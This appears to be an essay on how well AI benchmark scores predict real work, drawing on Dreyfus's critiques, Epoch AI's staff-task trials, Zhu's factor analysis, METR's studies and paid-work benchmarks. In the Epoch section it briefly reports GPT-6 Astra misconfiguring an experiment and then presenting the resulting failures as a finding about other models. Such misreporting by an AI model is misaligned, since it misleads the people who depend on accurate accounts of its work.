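A critic who discounts a pass is saying that the test's false-pass rate is higher than people had thought. If the rate is 60% rather than 5%, a pass is much weaker evidence of the ability. Raising the estimate after a pass is reasonable if the critic has evidence besides the pass itself. Deep Blue's critics did, because the machine could do nothing except play chess and its designers could explain how it won without general intelligence. A critic whose only evidence is that a machine passed will have to discount every future pass in the same way, so no result could change their mind.

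Someone can replace a test without holding either view. MMLU had stopped distinguishing between models, so its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. That doesn't imply he was denying what models had achieved on MMLU.

New tests can reveal real gaps. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and programming. Three people are a very small reference group, but an 85-point gap doesn't depend much on which people were tested.

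A low score on a new test is weak evidence that progress has been slow. Designers tend to discard questions that current models can answer, so scores on new tests would start low however fast models were improving. Later scores are more informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra passed 83% of families and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%.

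### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that rising scores could mislead in a more basic way. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon, because each branch brought him closer, even though climbing could never get him there.

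Dreyfus had evidence that AI was in this position. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found early success on simple tasks followed by stagnation. Pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. He argued that people rely on a vague awareness of the whole situation, a sense of what is essential and a tolerance for ambiguity. A digital computer could have none of these, he said, because it handles information in separate, exact pieces. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus still saw no reason to think anyone was making progress towards AI. He credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the "first step fallacy", the mistake of treating limited early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed.

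Models have kept improving on one harder test after another, which is evidence against an early limit. But if all the tests are exams with short, checkable answers, the gains may show only that the limit is further off. Progress is stronger evidence when it comes on tasks that sceptics had named as out of reach.

In 1965 Dreyfus classed translating ordinary language in context and recognizing varied, distorted patterns as intractable for digital computers. He thought they could manage chess, Go and difficult mathematical proofs only to a small extent. Digital computers now do all of these, and are far better than any person at chess and Go. In a reply called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) picked out another of Dreyfus's claims, that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

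Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of 1965 has held up better. Today's language models learn patterns from examples, and they did not come from adding more hand-written rules to the programs he criticized. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". He was right that the field needed a different approach, but he expected it to require an entirely different kind of computer, and neural networks run on digital ones. Rising scores could not have shown in 1965 whether the existing methods would stop improving, because scores measure only the progress a method has already made.

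### Agreeing before the result

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Dreyfus wanted researchers to meet in November 1967 and compare such predictions with reality. The chess prediction was clear enough to check, and it was wrong by 30 years. But Simon and Dreyfus had not agreed on what a computer champion would show about intelligence, so its arrival in 1997 did not settle their argument.

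The prediction about a theorem was too vague to check. Dreyfus describes a reviewer who praised a program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the proof dated from about AD 300. To settle such a claim, the two sides would have had to agree beforehand on what counted as new and important, and on who would decide.

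For a modern benchmark, the two sides would need to fix the model, its tools and its budget, and have someone write new questions that the developer had never seen. They would also need to agree on the human group, the pass mark, how many times the model must be right and how to correct the answer key. Otherwise the losing side could use any of these to explain the result away. For example, if they agreed only that the model must score 97% in one try, they could still argue about whether it was consistent.

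Most importantly, each side would have to say in advance how likely a system without the ability would be to pass. A sceptic who says 5% has agreed to be largely persuaded by a pass. If the sceptic says 60%, both sides know before spending any money that they need a different test, because a pass would do little to change the sceptic's mind. Either side could still decide later that the test was bad, but they would need new evidence.

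No fixed set of questions can settle whether a model can do everything that people find easy. Instead, the two sides could give sceptics a month and a set budget to find tasks that nine out of ten adults can do and the model cannot. Both sides would agree beforehand on how many such tasks the sceptics had to find. Picking out the model's failures would then be fair, because the result would depend on how hard they were to find.

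## How well test scores predict real work

An employer deciding whether to give a job to a model needs to know whether a good test score means good work on that job, not whether the model can do everything people find easy. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well test scores forecast a separately measured outcome. A university entrance exam has high predictive validity if the applicants who do best on it later get the best grades. For AI, the outcome might be whether a manager accepts the finished work, or how many hours the model saves.

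Most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. Real work often has none of these qualities. A manager who asks for "a chart for the report" may not know what it should show until a draft arrives. The right choice may depend on a conversation the team had last month. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good one, and even then two experienced colleagues may disagree.

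Tasks that are easy to test are easy to train on. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. A computer can check a program or a proof immediately, so a model can practise on huge numbers of them. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A benchmark made only of easily checked tasks is therefore likely to overstate how well a model does the parts of a job that are hard to check, even if every item is fair and no answers have leaked.

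Dhar and colleagues argue that an average score cannot predict results on a different mix of tasks, because two systems with the same average can fail on different tasks. Suppose half the tasks on a test are easy and half are hard, and one model solves only the easy ones while another solves only the hard ones. Both score 50%, but in a job where 90% of the tasks are easy, the first would succeed 90% of the time and the second 10%. A language model that can prove theorems but puts 9.11 and 9.9 in the wrong order is a mild case of the second.

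### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI, which publishes the Capabilities Index, has tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. The score was the percentage of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that the model's work met. At 100%, Epoch would be willing to automate the task.

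*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% across five kinds of task. Every output would have needed revision or deserved rejection if a person had submitted it. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

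*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. Two Claude models met the lower contractor standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck to their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to rely on a model to catch its own mistakes.

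A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still produce almost no usable work. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To produce acceptable work on half its attempts, it would have to meet each requirement about 97% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting mainly the easy ones. They found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

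The study is small. If it had used five tasks, and the difference between the two leading models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 25 points either way, so a 17-point lead might not hold up on other tasks. Epoch graded the work by hand, which is probably the only way to grade it, but graders who recognize a model's style may mark it differently. The grading standard is also one research group's idea of good work.

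The finding that no model passed any task also understates what models can do. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain.

### Two checks that disagree

Benchmark designers have tried to make tests more like jobs with "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether these measure anything that academic tests miss. Zhu used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench, and two tests of agents that deal with customers. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, counting each effort setting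 of a model separately.

Zhu first tested whether economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability. If they do, scores on them should rise and fall together even after allowing for what all twelve benchmarks share, forming a statistical factor of their own. Zhu counted a factor only if it accounted for more variation than the corresponding factor would in 95% of random datasets of the same size. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 average benchmarks, against a threshold of 1.79. The second accounted for only 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57, so it didn't count. Removing the trend over time still left only one factor, so by this check the economic benchmarks don't measure a distinct ability.

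Zhu also hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, using either their simple average or three factors extracted from them. The predictions were for models not used to fit the formula. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. With scores scaled to a variance of 1, the three factors had a mean squared error 0.037 lower than the average did, with an uncertainty range of 0.019 to 0.055. A single number therefore leaves out some information that is useful for prediction.

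These results are compatible because the checks require different amounts of evidence. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite large to stand out from chance, while a small improvement in prediction can show up clearly. But although the three factors improved predictions with linear formulas, which predicted best, they made predictions worse with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for paid work. This counts against the idea that paid work draws on a special ability, and is better evidence that one overall score is too crude for any of the benchmarks.

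Neither check shows whether the benchmarks predict real work, as Zhu acknowledges, because the hidden outcome was always another benchmark. The 77% is better read as a measure of how well benchmarks predict one another.

Even if an index predicted real work that well overall, it could still be a poor guide for a buyer. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor, so a ranking of models from different years is largely a ranking by age. A buyer usually chooses between models from the same few months. Suppose an index explains 77% of the variation in the quality of work across all models, and its errors are the same size everywhere. As the models under comparison get closer together on the index, it explains much less:

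| Spread of index scores among the models compared | Variation in work quality explained |
|---|---|
| The full spread | 77% |
| Half as wide | 46% |
| A quarter as wide | 17% |
| A tenth as wide | 3% |

An index can therefore correctly predict that Fable 5.2 will do better work than a model from 2023, yet give almost no indication of how Fable 5.2 will compare with GPT-6.2 Astra. On these assumptions, the 17-point difference on Epoch's tasks is unsurprising and doesn't show that the index is useless.

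### Tasks that call for judgement

METR, whose time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, ran into a similar limit. In April 2026 it listed early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks. One agent rewrote a 16,000-line program. The agents had a finished program to match, so there was little doubt about what counted as success.

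Models did less well when they had to decide what mattered. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit METR's text, and METR approved the final version.

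METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's own research, and METR staff scored the designs. These scores come close to measuring usefulness directly, because the staff are the ones who would use the designs. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

On the first task, designing evaluations, METR rated the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal also reports that none was good enough for METR to use. The rating and the staff's verdict can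 both be right, because a design can be borderline on a rating scale and still not be one that a busy researcher would choose to run. But calling the designs "useless" overstates the failure and hides a clear improvement in a year.

METR had only a few such tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgement is by nature harder to study and "especially to quantify". A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement, but not how fast it is happening.

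### Task lengths inside the companies

AI companies can also look at how well models do the work their own staff give them. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on these tasks than on the easier, verifiable ones in METR's original collection.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to calculate time horizons at 80% success. By Faisal's account, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with estimates for equally strong models, extrapolated from METR's chart using Epoch's index. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. AI 2027, a widely read forecast from 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 110 for both companies.

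A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Faisal gives a rate of one doubling every 3.6 months for METR's new chart, which would put performance on the companies' own work about 18 months behind performance on METR's tasks. Naam argues that the gap is growing, so 18 months would be too optimistic a forecast of when performance on that work will catch up.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Naam compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation, not with METR's measurements of the same models at 80% success. Using an 80% success rate also makes a gap look larger if success depends less on task length in real work than in tests. Suppose a model succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks in each of two sets, so its 50% horizon is one hour in both. METR's formula includes a steepness, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the steepness is 1, as in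 an orderly set of test items, the model's 80% horizon is 23 minutes. If the steepness is 0.4, because a short job can fail over a missing password or a misunderstood request, the 80% horizon is only about five minutes.

Staff also choose which tasks to give a model. If they keep the easy ones because explaining them takes longer than doing them, the model will look worse in the records than it would on a random sample of their work. If they hand over only tasks they expect it to manage, it will look better. Even so, these problems don't make it likely that a model with a nine-hour horizon on METR's kind of task would have the same horizon in an office.

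### Trials with people at work

A model that cannot finish a job alone may still help someone finish it faster. Researchers usually measure this with a randomized trial, which decides by chance who may use AI or for which tasks, so that differences in the people or the work are unlikely to explain a difference in results. In METR's first such trial, published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are now several generations old.

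In February 2026 METR announced that it was redesigning its follow-up trial because wider use of AI had produced selection effects. As AI tools improve and programmers come to rely on them, the programmers who stay in a trial, and the tasks they are willing to risk doing by hand, are no longer typical. For example, suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long by hand, and AI saves 60% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The true saving is 30%. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, only a third of the tasks in the trial will be of that kind, and the measured saving will be 20%. Tasks are still assigned at random, but the result applies only to the unusual set of tasks in the trial.

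METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on the same task. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a model run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

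This result is better evidence about work than a benchmark score because it includes the time people spend explaining, checking and correcting. It compares working with the newer model to working with the older one, not to working without AI. The task was also unusually easy to check for a piece of research, since anyone can time a script. If such tasks take up a third of a researcher's week and the rest doesn't change, a 1.8-fold speed-up on them makes the whole week only about 1.17 times as productive. The overall gain depends at least as much on what happens to the other two-thirds.

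### Tests built from paid work

Using real projects in a test is cheaper than running a trial, but somebody still has to judge the results. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real projects, but its automatic tests check only whether a fix works. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the software. Research listed in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that many of the fixes that pass would not be good enough to merge.

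The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects in 23 fields that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent at launch produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7%. The most common fault, found in 45.6% of failures, was work below a professional standard, and 35.7% of failures involved incomplete or malformed files. A multiple-choice test cannot detect these faults. The agents tested are too old for the percentages to describe the models of December 2026.

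GDPx, a much newer benchmark from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks made with 14 specialist companies, in fields that include chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November but described it as bad at software engineering. On Epoch's staff tasks, the same model scored 17 points below Fable 5.2.

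Both rankings may be correct, because no single collection of tasks represents all paid work. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. They criticize other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Which fields a benchmark should cover depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how AI will affect national employment needs a benchmark that covers common jobs, while an investor in chip design may need only one column of GDPx. The best model overall may not be the best at a particular job, and Zhu likewise recommends reporting benchmarks separately.

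### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

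There is good evidence that progress has been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, but these rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Naam finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Solved open problems in mathematics fit the same pattern, since a computer can check even a highly original proof.

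Models have also improved at open-ended work. Opus 5.5 was borderline on a task that every model had clearly failed a year earlier, and Epoch has handed part of its charting to a model. The best average on Epoch's staff tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%, and with so few tasks some of the rise could be chance. These results suggest that open-ended ability started lower than skill at checkable tasks and has risen more slowly, or less steadily. They would be hard to explain if a fixed barrier kept models from learning judgement.

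Whether the gap between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks is widening depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose success rises from 90% to 98% on verifiable tasks and from 40% to 60% on open-ended ones. The gap in success rates shrinks from 50 points to 38. But the failure rate falls to a fifth of its earlier level on verifiable tasks and only to two-thirds on open-ended ones, so by that measure the gap widens. Time horizons also tend to show it widening, because they can keep growing after success rates approach 100%.

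A more important disagreement is whether practice on proofs and programs also improves a model's sense of which questions are worth asking. If so, performance on open-ended work should improve after performance on checkable work, with a delay. If not, developers will need a separate source of feedback for each kind of judgement, and some of that feedback takes years to arrive. The 2026 results show some improvement on both kinds of task, but they can't settle the question because developers may also have trained the newer models directly on open-ended work. A company could test this by training two copies of a model, giving one of them extra practice only on checkable tasks, and having people grade both on work like Epoch's without knowing which is which.
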